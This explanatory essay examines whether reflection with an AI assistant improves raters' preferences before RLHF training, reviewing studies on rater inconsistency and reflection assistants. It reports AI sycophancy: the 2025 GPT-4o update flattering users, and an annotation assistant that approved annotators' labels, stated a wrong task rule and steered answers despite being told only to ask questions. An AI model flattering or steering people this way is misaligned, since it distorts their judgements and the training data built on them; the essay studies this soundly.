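# Does reflection with an AI assistant improve people's stated preferences by their own standards, before a model is trained on them?

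## From a person's answer to a trained model, and where reflection comes in

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from predicting the next word in very large collections of text. After this training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave such a model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the name, followed by scraps of unrelated web text. Developers therefore train the model further, partly on people's stated preferences. Someone reads two replies and chooses the better one, and the developers adjust the model to produce more replies like it.

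The method can be no better than the answers people give, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of those answers reflect no settled preference. One proposed remedy is to let people think through their answers with an AI assistant first, then train the model on the answers they reach.

Suppose a rater is comparing two chatbot replies to a man who wants to quit a secure job he dislikes. Reply A praises his courage and encourages him to quit. Reply B is also friendly, but before offering a view it asks how many months he could live on his savings. She picks A. After talking the case over with an AI assistant that asks her questions, she picks B. Should the developers train on her second choice rather than her first?

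### How a choice becomes a training signal

Training on such choices is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote sample replies to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used pairwise comparisons from these rankings to train a reward model, which scores replies by predicting what people would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely, while penalising the language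 model for drifting too far from the version trained to imitate the contractors.

The reward model gives every reply a number. If reply A scores a and reply B scores b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the reward model puts A one point ahead. If the dataset holds the rater's first choice, A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens A's lead a little. If it holds her second choice, B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly.

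The formula uses only the difference between the scores. A choice therefore records only that the rater preferred one reply to another, and Lambert points out that the preferred reply need not be correct or even good. The formula also leaves out the rater's reasons. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer one reply on an eight-step scale, then reduce the answer to a win or loss before training the reward model.

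Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money, so the data could not show whether the same person would have chosen differently an hour later. Contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The reward models correctly predicted 72 percent of the choices made by contractors whose data they had trained on, and about 70 percent of those made by other contractors. By that rough measure, a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

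RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In his textbook, which he revised in September 2026, Lambert places it alongside training models to imitate written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. AI models also supply some of the preference data that once came from people, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

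An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model in April 2025 suggests what can happen when quick approval becomes a target. The update made the model sycophantic, which means it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, one of the changes was an extra reward signal built from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It had already conceded, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Since several changes went out at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks. But a click on a pleasing reply is much the same kind of evidence as the rater's first vote for reply A.

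### Where a reflection step would sit

Developers could add a reflection step after a rater reads the two replies and before her choice enters the dataset, without changing any later step. Her first answer is the preference she states without any structured reflection, and her reflected answer is the one she states after it. A reflection assistant is an AI system that helps her examine her preference in between. She could also reflect alone, usually in writing and from fixed questions. This unassisted reflection is the obvious comparison for the assistant.

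The reflection step could also come later or earlier. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting a first judgement in the situation where it arises and letting people return to it once they have seen the consequences. The rater would then look again after the man had quit or stayed, which hardly any labelling job allows. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, put reflection before the participants labelled anything for the test. In one of their studies, participants watched a simulated agent pick apples among its neighbours' orchards and explained whether it behaved "respectfully". A language model then suggested which features each participant was relying on, along with some they had not mentioned, and asked whether these mattered. A second language model, acting as that person's own reward model, used the whole conversation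 to judge new behaviour.

All this assumes that it is clear whose preferences count. Economists call a person a principal when someone else acts on their behalf, and *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) uses the term for people who have trouble telling an AI agent what they want. Here, the principal is the person whose preferences an AI system is meant to serve. In the example, the principal is the rater, assuming her instructions ask which reply she would want from her own chatbot. The principal is harder to identify in real labelling. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged replies to prompts they had not written, and had to infer what the writer wanted from the text alone. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled the edge cases. Ouyang and colleagues therefore claimed only to have aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular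 group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

The rater's own standards are the criteria she, not the researcher, uses to judge one of her answers better than another. She may think that good advice respects a person's courage, or that it must not leave him unable to pay the rent, and quite possibly both. How the man fares matters to her standards to the extent that she cares about it, as she presumably does. But whether he fares well is a different question from whether she stands by B as her answer.

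### Three claims

The argument for training on reflected answers needs three claims: reflection changes a person's answers, the changed answers are better by the person's own standards, and a model trained on them serves the person better. Each claim needs its own evidence, though it is easy to assume that one follows from another because all three seem true in a case like the rater's.

A change is not necessarily an improvement. The rater may have been nearly indifferent, so asking her again might have produced B without any reflection (retest change). The assistant may have mentioned the man's savings but not his misery at work, so that her answer changed because of what the assistant selected rather than her own reasons (steering). The change also may not last. In the trial reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), reflection shifted some of the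 attitudes people reported, but after a group discussion most outcomes were similar across all conditions.

A considered account can also describe a person less accurately than a quick one. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared people's stated reasons for wanting AI help with what predicted their actual choices. Urgency had almost no relation to those choices, while the effort a task required had a fairly strong one (a correlation of about 0.6). Yet people mentioned urgency in 66 percent of the accounts they gave after the task, compared with 20 percent of the justifications they gave on the spot, and they mentioned effort in only 32 percent of the later accounts. Choices are an imperfect standard because people regret some of them, but that doesn't show that considered accounts are more accurate. A person's confidence in an account doesn't show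 that it is accurate either. Ellis and Huang found that as few as two observed choices predicted a person's preferences as well as the instructions that person had written for an AI, and that people often picked the less accurate of the two methods to represent them.

Even if the rater's second answer is better by her own standards, the reward model used to train the chatbot learns only that she chose B, not why. She might have chosen it because it asked about money, because it asked any question at all, or because it held back praise. A chatbot trained on the wrong interpretation could question people who only want a recipe. Her label is also one among tens of thousands, and a shared reward model may serve the average rater better while serving her worse. Lambert adds that people's preferences change over time, whereas the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward. People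 who use the finished chatbot have also usually not reflected. The man may take reply B for a brush-off and close the window, and the rater might do the same on a bad day.

How much the model gains from better answers also depends on the kind of error in the first ones. Suppose nine in ten raters would choose reply B over reply A on reflection, but each first answer has a one-in-five chance of being reversed by a random slip. Then 74 percent of first answers still favour B, and the reward model learns to score B higher, though by a smaller margin. Reflection would add little here that more data could not. If most raters instead favour A at first because it is warmer, collecting more first answers only makes the reward model more likely to score A higher, while reflection could correct the raters' answers.

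Blair and colleagues' reward models predicted participants' judgements more accurately than a similar system without the reflective dialogue. Accuracy was 68 percent versus 59 percent among 21 participants in the apple study, and 65 percent versus 53 percent among 9 participants who judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, though the second difference is only borderline significant. In both studies the participants gave the test labels after the dialogue, so the results show that the dialogue helped to predict what people said afterwards, but cannot show that their judgements had improved. The results also concern the reward model's predictions, not the behaviour of an agent trained on them. Only 7 of 21 participants in the first study and 1 of 9 in the second went back to revise their view in the part of the system built for that purpose. Blair and colleagues report a gain in accuracy even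 where opinions stayed fixed, which suggests that the dialogue may have worked largely by getting people to explain themselves more fully.

### Mistakes of fact and changes of preference

Some changes of mind are easy to score. Suppose reply A had also told the man that he could draw unemployment benefit from the day he resigned, which is false where he lives. If the rater misses the error at first and catches it on reflection, her second answer is better, and anyone can check this without asking about her standards. Lambert similarly contrasts the question of who is president, which has a right answer, with the choice between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, where he asks how anyone would decide which is better.

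Once the facts are settled, the rater still has to weigh encouragement against caution, and there is no outside standard for checking that judgment. A researcher who marks B as correct because prudence is wise is using their own standards instead of the rater's. So a trial in which an AI conversation corrects false beliefs gives little evidence about whether these conversations improve preferences, even if the two kinds of conversation look much alike.

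Many real cases mix a correction with a change in values. The rater may have preferred A because she assumed the man had savings, then noticed on rereading that his message never mentions any. That part of her change is a correction, and we can check it against his message. But she could accept that his savings are unknown and still prefer A, because she thinks a man who has finally made up his mind needs support more than a question about his bank balance. An experiment that records only the switch from A to B cannot separate the correction from the change in what she values.

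### What would make her second answer an improvement

Researchers first need to know whether she would have switched anyway. They could compare her with similar raters who simply answer again after the same interval, and with others who reflect alone. If the transcript shows that she raised the question of savings herself, the switch looks more like her own reasoning than if the assistant introduced it. A harder test would give comparable raters an assistant that dwells on the downsides of staying in a job one hates. If they end up firmly preferring A, and are just as satisfied with their reasoning, then the preference raters reach depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

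The assessment has to include her own judgement, because the standards are hers. She could look at both answers with the reasons she gave for each, preferably without being told which the researchers hope she will favour, and say which one she stands by. This judgement is her endorsement. If she is asked for it at the end of the session, she may favour B because she has just spent a quarter of an hour arriving at it. Asking again days or weeks later, for a delayed endorsement, is more informative, but doesn't settle why her later judgement should be the one that counts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines dissatisfaction from the person's standpoint at the time of evaluation, so a different date can give a different result.

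It would also help to know which other cases her new answer applies to. She might want the chatbot to ask a man with children about savings but not a student leaving a summer job, and a reward model cannot learn that distinction from a single comparison. Testing whether a chatbot trained on her second answer serves her better would require training one model on people's first answers and another on the same people's answers after reflection. Those people would then judge both models' replies to new messages without knowing which model wrote each reply.

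## What first answers contain

Whether reflection could help the rater depends on what was wrong with her first answer. If she chose reply A without noticing that the man never mentioned his savings, a few minutes' thought might be enough to correct it. If she had no view about either reply, or understood "better" differently from the people who wrote her instructions, the effect of more thinking is much less clear.

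### Answers without a settled preference

People will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared answers the same people gave interviewers months apart, and found that on several political issues the earlier answers barely predicted the later ones. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues, who summarise this literature for AI developers, add that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results shift sharply when a survey offers "I don't know". Their clearest example from AI training data is a person who wrote "Hello" to a chatbot, got a friendly offer of help, and scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times.

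In other cases people do care about the matter but work out a preference only when someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one option over another and yet rate the second one higher on a numerical scale. The rater could pick reply A over reply B because A's warmth stands out when she has to choose, but give B the higher score when she rates each reply separately and checks what it covers. Neither answer would be a mistake, and it wouldn't be obvious which one showed her real preference.

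Preferences of this kind depend on how the options are presented. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a framing effect, in which people choose differently when given a 90 percent survival rate than when given the equivalent 10 percent mortality rate. Order can matter too. B may seem cold if the rater reads A first, and A may seem to have skipped the question of money if she starts with B.

A rater with a firm preference can also answer a different question from the one the developers meant to ask. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. The second might choose A and the other two B, even if all three agree about what a man in his position needs. Repeating the question would not reveal the problem, because each rater would give the same answer again.

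### Sorting answers by their consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues draw four categories from this research, each with its own treatment. The last column below shows how they classified 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to the same chatbot reply.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Leave out or give less weight | 25 |
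| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever stands out at the time | Improve the question, interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention, such as a high score for a reply that only repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet fully formed | Train on it | 1 |

To tell the categories apart, they propose asking the same question again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and comparing answers to different questions about the same value. They had to use existing datasets, few of which were designed for such checks, and they did not test whether the order of the options affected answers.

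The 44 cases come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), a collection of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants scored each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number up to 100 without showing it to them. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, and counted a gap of 15 points or more between the scores as an inconsistency. In their main analysis, 20 percent of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In a wider pool of almost 44,000 pairs, with the same similarity threshold, 55 percent were, so the estimate evidently depends heavily on which pairs are included.

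Ghafouri and colleagues classified only inconsistent cases, so, as they acknowledge, we cannot tell from the counts in the table what share of all PRISM answers are non-attitudes. They based the classification mostly on the content of the exchange. They classed all 18 greetings and pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could not think what preference such a score might express. When one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, the researchers classed this as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. These readings are sensible, but the scores alone would not have separated the two groups, since the average gap was 37 points for non-attitudes and 33 for constructed preferences.

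PRISM's design may also explain some of the gaps. Participants saw up to four models' replies together on the first turn and two replies from a single model on later turns, so the same greeting might score 100 beside a clumsy alternative and 50 beside a warmer one. Some identical replies may have appeared side by side, in which case a gap between their scores would not reflect a change over time.

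To study the effect of rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown, though it is hard to see a substantive difference between the two.

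The two software security requests are less clearly equivalent. One asks how a researcher would look for weaknesses in an app without exploiting them, while the other omits that assurance and asks for detailed steps. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. About 22 percent of raters scored these two requests more than 30 points apart, and some may have had good reason. Only 5 percent showed so large a gap on a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, so carelessness alone probably does not explain the gaps on the other pairs.

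### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. If so, unstable answers add noise to the training signal and also bias it towards treating requests as harmless.

To find the inconsistent raters, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

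inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same rater's scores were grouped at random.

A low ratio means the rater scored requests on the same theme more alike than chance would produce. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, so their answers contained some structure. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

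Both effects are smaller than the headline figures suggest. The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only six or seven points. For the labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority view on whether a prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11 percent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published 18.6 percent appears to be the sum of the two.

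A more serious difficulty is that the ratio compares one person's scores for different requests, so it does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Li and colleagues had built their prompts to range from benign to plainly harmful. A rater who gives 80 to every request that touches on self-harm has a low ratio. A rater who gives 20 to a question about which risks to avoid and 95 to a request for instructions has a high ratio, though she may have read more carefully. Filtering raters by this ratio could therefore remove the people who draw the finest distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers cannot simply screen out one type of rater.

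### When people simply answer again

Asking people the same question twice, with no reflection in between, measures how much their answers change without it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI replies and repeated the task three days later. They favoured the same reply in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. When they had at first found one reply only slightly better, they favoured it again 59 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models.

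Ten people are too few to fix the rate. But even if 68 percent were exactly right, it would not follow that a third of the preferences were unreal. Treat each answer as a plain choice between A and B, and suppose that everyone has a settled preference but slips one time in five. Two answers agree when both are correct or both are slips:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Now suppose instead that people have a perfectly settled preference in 36 percent of comparisons and toss a mental coin in the other 64 percent. Half of the coin tosses will match by luck:

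0.36 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.68.

Under the first account, everyone has a preference in every comparison, while under the second, people have no preference in most comparisons. A third round of answers would not show which account is right, because both predict that all three answers will match 52 percent of the time. Their predictions differ only from the fourth answer on. Consistent answers don't prove that a rater has a preference either, since a rater who always picked the longer reply without reading it would give the same answer every time.

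In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) repeated their questions often enough to look for patterns. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including their number of dependent children, expected years of life gained, past drinking and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came back twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

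When people faced the same kidney choice repeatedly, on average 6 to 20 percent of their answers differed from their own usual answer. At 20 percent, any two of a person's answers to the same choice would agree about two-thirds of the time, so the least stable kidney choices were about as unstable as the comparisons of AI replies.

People changed their answers significantly more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs. In the easiest comparisons, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and in the hardest, they split four against four. Answers were also less stable among people who took more features into account, and somewhat less stable when people took longer to respond. The people who changed their answers seem to care about several things and not to have settled how to weigh them. If they had no view about who should get a kidney, they would have changed their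 answers just as often in the easy comparisons.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, and the choices would look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of view and ignore the effects of fatigue. They conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell the two apart.

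Models were less accurate at predicting the choices of people whose answers were less stable. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on some of one person's answers and tested it on others, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. For a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, because if a person departs from their usual answer one time in five, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong equally often. But in the least stable group, models trained on a single session mostly did worse the further ahead they had to predict, which suggests that these people's priorities were also drifting. Developers who collect data only once would miss any such drift. It is uncertain how far these results apply to chatbot training, because the participants were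 laypeople judging invented patients, and about two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions.

### How well people know what they prefer

People's choices can be fairly stable even when they are wrong about what drives them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, 50 office workers made 750 choices about which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. Their choices were driven by effort, not urgency, but when they ranked what mattered to them, they put urgency first on average. The paper calls this a complete inversion, which is too strong because the average ranks were close, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, where 1 is most important.

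The paper also estimates how much accuracy is lost by predicting people's choices from their stated rankings. A rule based on those rankings gave urgency 40 percent of the weight and effort 30 percent, and it predicted 57.7 percent of choices. Equal weights for all four features predicted 58.9 percent. A rule that gave effort 55 percent and urgency nothing predicted 61.3 percent, though its weights came from choices in the same experiment. The 40–30 split also turns a gap of about a tenth of a rank into a large difference in weight. The evidence that people misjudge the role of urgency is reasonable, but the measured loss of accuracy is small and partly reflects how the researchers built the rules.

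PRISM shows a similar gap. Before talking to any model, participants rated how important qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity were to them. These ratings correlated only weakly with their ratings of the same qualities after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversation, the model or the task design could explain some of the difference.

Ellis and Huang tested whether the problem lies in people's preferences or in how they put them into words. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then, with those choices still in view, write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The participants then made 13 new choices. An agent given no information about the person predicted 65 percent of these, one given the written instructions predicted 71 percent, and one given the earlier choices predicted 74 percent. Ellis and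 Huang also had Claude Opus 4.5, the language model behind these agents, write instructions from each person's earlier choices, and an agent given these predicted 73 percent. This suggests that written instructions could contain nearly all the useful information, but that people left some of it out. The result depends on which model writes the instructions, since those written by GPT-5.4 did no better than the participants' own.

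Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Many people take a sure prize over an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller one. Standard economic theory holds that the preference should not reverse, because both chances have fallen to a quarter of what they were. Among participants who never showed such reversals, Ellis and Huang found no significant gap between instructions and choices. Each additional reversal went with a loss of 4.1 percentage points for the instructions and 2.6 for the choices. When one agent was more accurate, only 56 percent of participants picked it, which is not statistically different from guessing.

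### What reflection could repair

The kidney study gives the best reason to expect reflection to help. Its participants changed their answers most when several considerations conflicted, and a person can examine such a conflict by setting out the considerations and asking which matters more. The rater faces this kind of conflict when she chooses between encouragement and caution. After reflecting, she may find the two replies about equally good, in which case a tie would be a more accurate label than A or B.

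The lottery experiment suggests that an assistant's questions might also bring out preferences that people have but describe incompletely. But Claude wrote its better instructions from the person's choices, not from a conversation, so the experiment does not show that a conversation would work.

Reflection can't improve a preference that a person doesn't have. If an assistant pressed him, the man who gave a greeting 10, 50 and 100 could presumably give a reason for one of these scores, and he might repeat it a week later. But he would have formed that preference during the conversation, and anyone who trained a reward model on it would be treating it as something he had wanted from chatbots all along. It would be safer to let raters say they have no preference, or to leave such exchanges out of the data.

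A badly worded question needs a different fix. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean supportive can think about her answer for an hour and become more certain of it, while the developers still read it as a judgement about information. An assistant might reveal the misunderstanding, but correcting it for her alone would not change the other raters' labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing such words with specific criteria and examples, and asking about each quality separately. Developers would have to make these changes before anyone starts reflecting.

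## What the assistant does in a reflection session

Suppose the rater still picks reply A after the developers have made clear what they mean by "better". A reflection session takes her from that choice to a second one in seven steps. Most of these steps appear in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025), which describes an assistant for data annotators, the people who label text for AI training. The researchers instructed Claude 3 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, to question annotators about a label they had just chosen, much as Socrates asked people to defend their claims.

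| Step | What goes in | What comes out in the rater's case |
|---|---|---|
| Record the first answer | The man's message and both replies | A, "somewhat sure" |
| Ask for reasons | Her choice of A | A is warmer, and he needs courage more than questions |
| Separate what she knows from what she assumes | Her reasons and his message | Known: he dislikes a secure job and wants to quit. Assumed: he can afford to |
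| Restate her reasons as a hypothesis | Her reasons, with the assumption marked | "You prefer A because he needs courage, as long as he can afford to leave." She agrees, but adds that B's tone put her off |
| Raise cases or opposing views | The corrected hypothesis | If he had a year's savings, A. If he had two months', B. If B opened with some praise, B in either case |
| Ask for the answer again | The original question and replies | B, "somewhat sure" |
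| Let her confirm, revise or say she doesn't know | Both answers, with her reasons for each | She confirms B for a man whose savings are unknown |

The assistant did not have to bring up money here, because reply B already had.

### Where the steps go wrong

The rater has to record her first answer before the assistant says anything, so that it can be compared with her second. Khadar and colleagues made annotators choose one of two labels at this point and offered "Not Sure" only after the discussion, so that everyone would have a claim to defend. But this forces a person with no view to invent one, and any later switch then looks like a change of mind. A separate question about confidence partly made up for this. It would be simpler to offer the rater "no preference" from the start and end the session if she picks it.

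Asking people for reasons carries a different risk, because the reasons they give may have little to do with what they chose. The office workers, for example, overstated the role of urgency in their choices of email. An assistant can make this worse by favouring reasons that are easy to put into words. The assistant for annotators asked them to quote the passages that supported their label and explain how each one did so. The rater can easily quote A's praise, but if B's fault is its tone, she may have no single sentence to quote.

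To separate what the rater knows from what she assumes, the assistant has to distinguish facts from values. "He can afford to leave" is an assumption about the man, but "A man who has finally made up his mind deserves support" is one of the rater's standards, and an assistant that lists it as an unproven assumption is arguing with her. The assistant may also get the facts wrong, and in the annotation study its most harmful error was to misdescribe the task. Annotators had to judge, for example, whether a sentence about Litvinenko dying "in his home in London" expressed the relation "lived in". The assistant told some of them that a sentence had to state the relation outright, although an implied relation counted. Some changed their labels as a result, and one praised the assistant for making the rule clear.

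An assistant's restatement can be neater than what the person actually thinks, and the person may accept it anyway. Khadar and colleagues found that almost every message from the assistant repeated or summarised what the annotator had said, and they found only one case in which an annotator indicated a misunderstanding. They take this as a sign that the assistant summarises well. But its messages were also about four times as long as the annotators', and people doing a paid task have little reason to dispute a flattering paraphrase. Keeping the annotators' own words beside the summary would help them notice differences.

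Cases are most informative when they change one thing at a time. One annotator found a product review sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The assistant asked whether the title "Didn't Like This At All" would have changed that judgement. The annotator said it would, which showed that the play on words had made the difference. The rater similarly discovers that much of her objection to B is to its tone.

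The choice of cases can also push a person in one direction. When another annotator called a review straightforward, the assistant asked whether any part of it might be sarcastic or ironic. The annotator found such a part and changed the label. An assistant that asks only for evidence against the first answer will probably produce more changes than one that also asks for evidence for it, regardless of which answer is better.

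The assistant should give no sign of what it thinks of the person's reasoning before it asks for the answer again. But the most common type of message from the annotators' assistant approved the annotator's label, and it encouraged one annotator to enter "Sarcastic" again with high confidence. The share of labels that annotators felt very sure about rose from 58 to 85 percent. One annotator explained that if the chatbot could follow the reasoning, other people presumably could too. Some of this confidence therefore came from the assistant's approval, so the increase is weak evidence that the annotators had come closer to their own standards.

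At the last step, "I don't know" has to be as easy to choose as the other answers. Only 6 of the 266 final labels in the annotation study were "Not Sure", although the sarcasm task used reviews on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The discussions may have settled people's doubts, but an assistant that approves most of what people say would also leave few of them unsure. If the rater ends the session unsure, the record should show whether she finds the replies equally good or has no view.

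### Who supplies the considerations

An assistant can only ask questions, leaving every consideration to the rater, or it can supply some considerations itself, as arguments or as a map of options. Either approach can be non-directive, meaning that the assistant asks and organises but doesn't recommend an answer. Only asking questions keeps the rater's reasons her own, but if it never occurs to her that the man may have children, asking why she prefers A is unlikely to bring them up. An assistant that supplies considerations can mention the children, but her answer may then depend on which considerations it mentions.

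People leave a lot out when they reflect without help. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to each write about one of four decisions: whether to work part-time or full-time, have children, buy or rent a home, or move away. A chatbot introduced the topic and encouraged detail but otherwise stayed passive. Three coders then sorted the participants' thoughts into seven categories: beliefs, difficulties, experiences, feelings, intentions, insights drawn from past experience, and other people's perspectives. The researchers had refined these categories on six earlier participants.

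The breadth of a person's reflection was the number of categories they used, and its depth was the share of their thoughts that came with reasons. For example, "The housing market is so expensive right now" counted as a bare thought, while the same person's remark that renting was hard because not every landlord accepts pets counted as an elaborated one.

On average, people used 3.2 of the seven categories, and nobody used them all. Nearly everyone stated beliefs, while other people's perspectives and insights from the past were the rarest. About 80 percent elaborated fewer than half of their thoughts. Yet people rated the breadth and depth of their reflection at nearly 4 out of 5. Tarvirdians and colleagues conclude that people overestimated their own reflection, though it is unclear how many categories a rating of 4 should correspond to. In the same questionnaire, 80 percent said they would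 have liked support from a chatbot, mainly to point out what they had overlooked or to help them think more deeply.

A narrow reflection can still be a good one. One participant, whose husband was terminally ill, wrote that they would not have time to dedicate to a child. Thoughts from four more categories probably would not have improved on that reason. Tarvirdians and colleagues do not treat their measures as ratings of how good a reflection is.

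An assistant could use the categories as a compromise between asking questions and supplying considerations. If the rater has talked only about her own beliefs, it could ask how the decision might look to someone close to the man. This would point her to a kind of consideration but leave her to think of the partner, the children or the friend who quit last year. Tarvirdians and colleagues propose prompts like this, but they did not test an assistant that uses them or examine whether reflection changed anyone's decision.

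### An assistant that mostly asks

Khadar and colleagues did test an active assistant, with 133 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person labelled an Amazon review as sarcastic or not, and judged whether a sentence expressed a "lived in" or "died in" relation. They discussed each label with the assistant, sending at least two messages, and then labelled the text again. The study took about 20 minutes.

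The sarcasm task had no answer key, but the relation task had one for some of its sentences. Khadar and colleagues measured accuracy on 21 of those sentences, and it rose from 54 to 65 percent. They compared this with a 2018 study in which annotators discussed the same material in real time and accuracy rose from 47 to 49 percent. But the two studies had different participants, and nobody in the new study answered twice without a discussion, so some of the gain could have come from answering a second time.

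The gain is also small in absolute terms. Of 71 labels, 38 were right before the discussion and 46 after it. Annotators gained nine correct labels on sentences that did not express the relation and lost one on sentences that did. Since 45 of the labels were for sentences that did not express it, a person who always answered "not expressed" would have scored 63 percent, close to the annotators' 65 percent after the discussion.

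The assistant's mistaken rule about explicit statements pushed people in this direction. Khadar and colleagues report that the assistant rarely made this error and more often corrected misunderstandings of the task, so the rule may explain only a little of the gain. Still, the figures cannot show whether people read more closely or became stricter about what counts as a relation.

The sarcasm task is closer to the rater's problem because it depends more on judgement. After the discussion, people switched 6 percent of the sarcasm labels from one side to the other, compared with 24 percent of the relation labels, so most of the changes came from the task where a mistake is easier to identify. The sarcasm discussions could still have been useful if people kept the same label for better reasons.

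Although the assistant was instructed to ask questions, it told one annotator outright which label it thought was more accurate. Another felt that it would never accept their inference, and a third complained of "an echo chamber". Most participants liked the assistant, and one described it as a slightly improved version of journaling.

### A map of options

In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that supplies the considerations in advance, as a branching map of questions. Each option leads to further questions, and each path ends in a possible answer. If a landlord asks a chatbot how to push out a tenant who has no formal lease, the map begins with what the landlord wants, which could be the lawful procedure, an illegal eviction or a chance to vent. Later questions cover the harm that helping might do, then whether to refuse, explain or find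 a harmless way to help, and how to word the reply. Maps for requests like this one contained 173 questions and 394 answers on average.

One AI agent wrote each map, a second looked for faults and a third fixed them. The second agent checked, among other things, that no plausible option was missing and that no option committed a person to more than its wording conveyed. The researchers developed the standards for these checks with one expert in each field, and the results then matched the experts' judgments on 91 percent of new test cases. The expert for chatbot behaviour was an alignment researcher, who therefore helped to shape all the maps on that subject. These maps centre on the conflict between giving people what they ask for and preventing harm.

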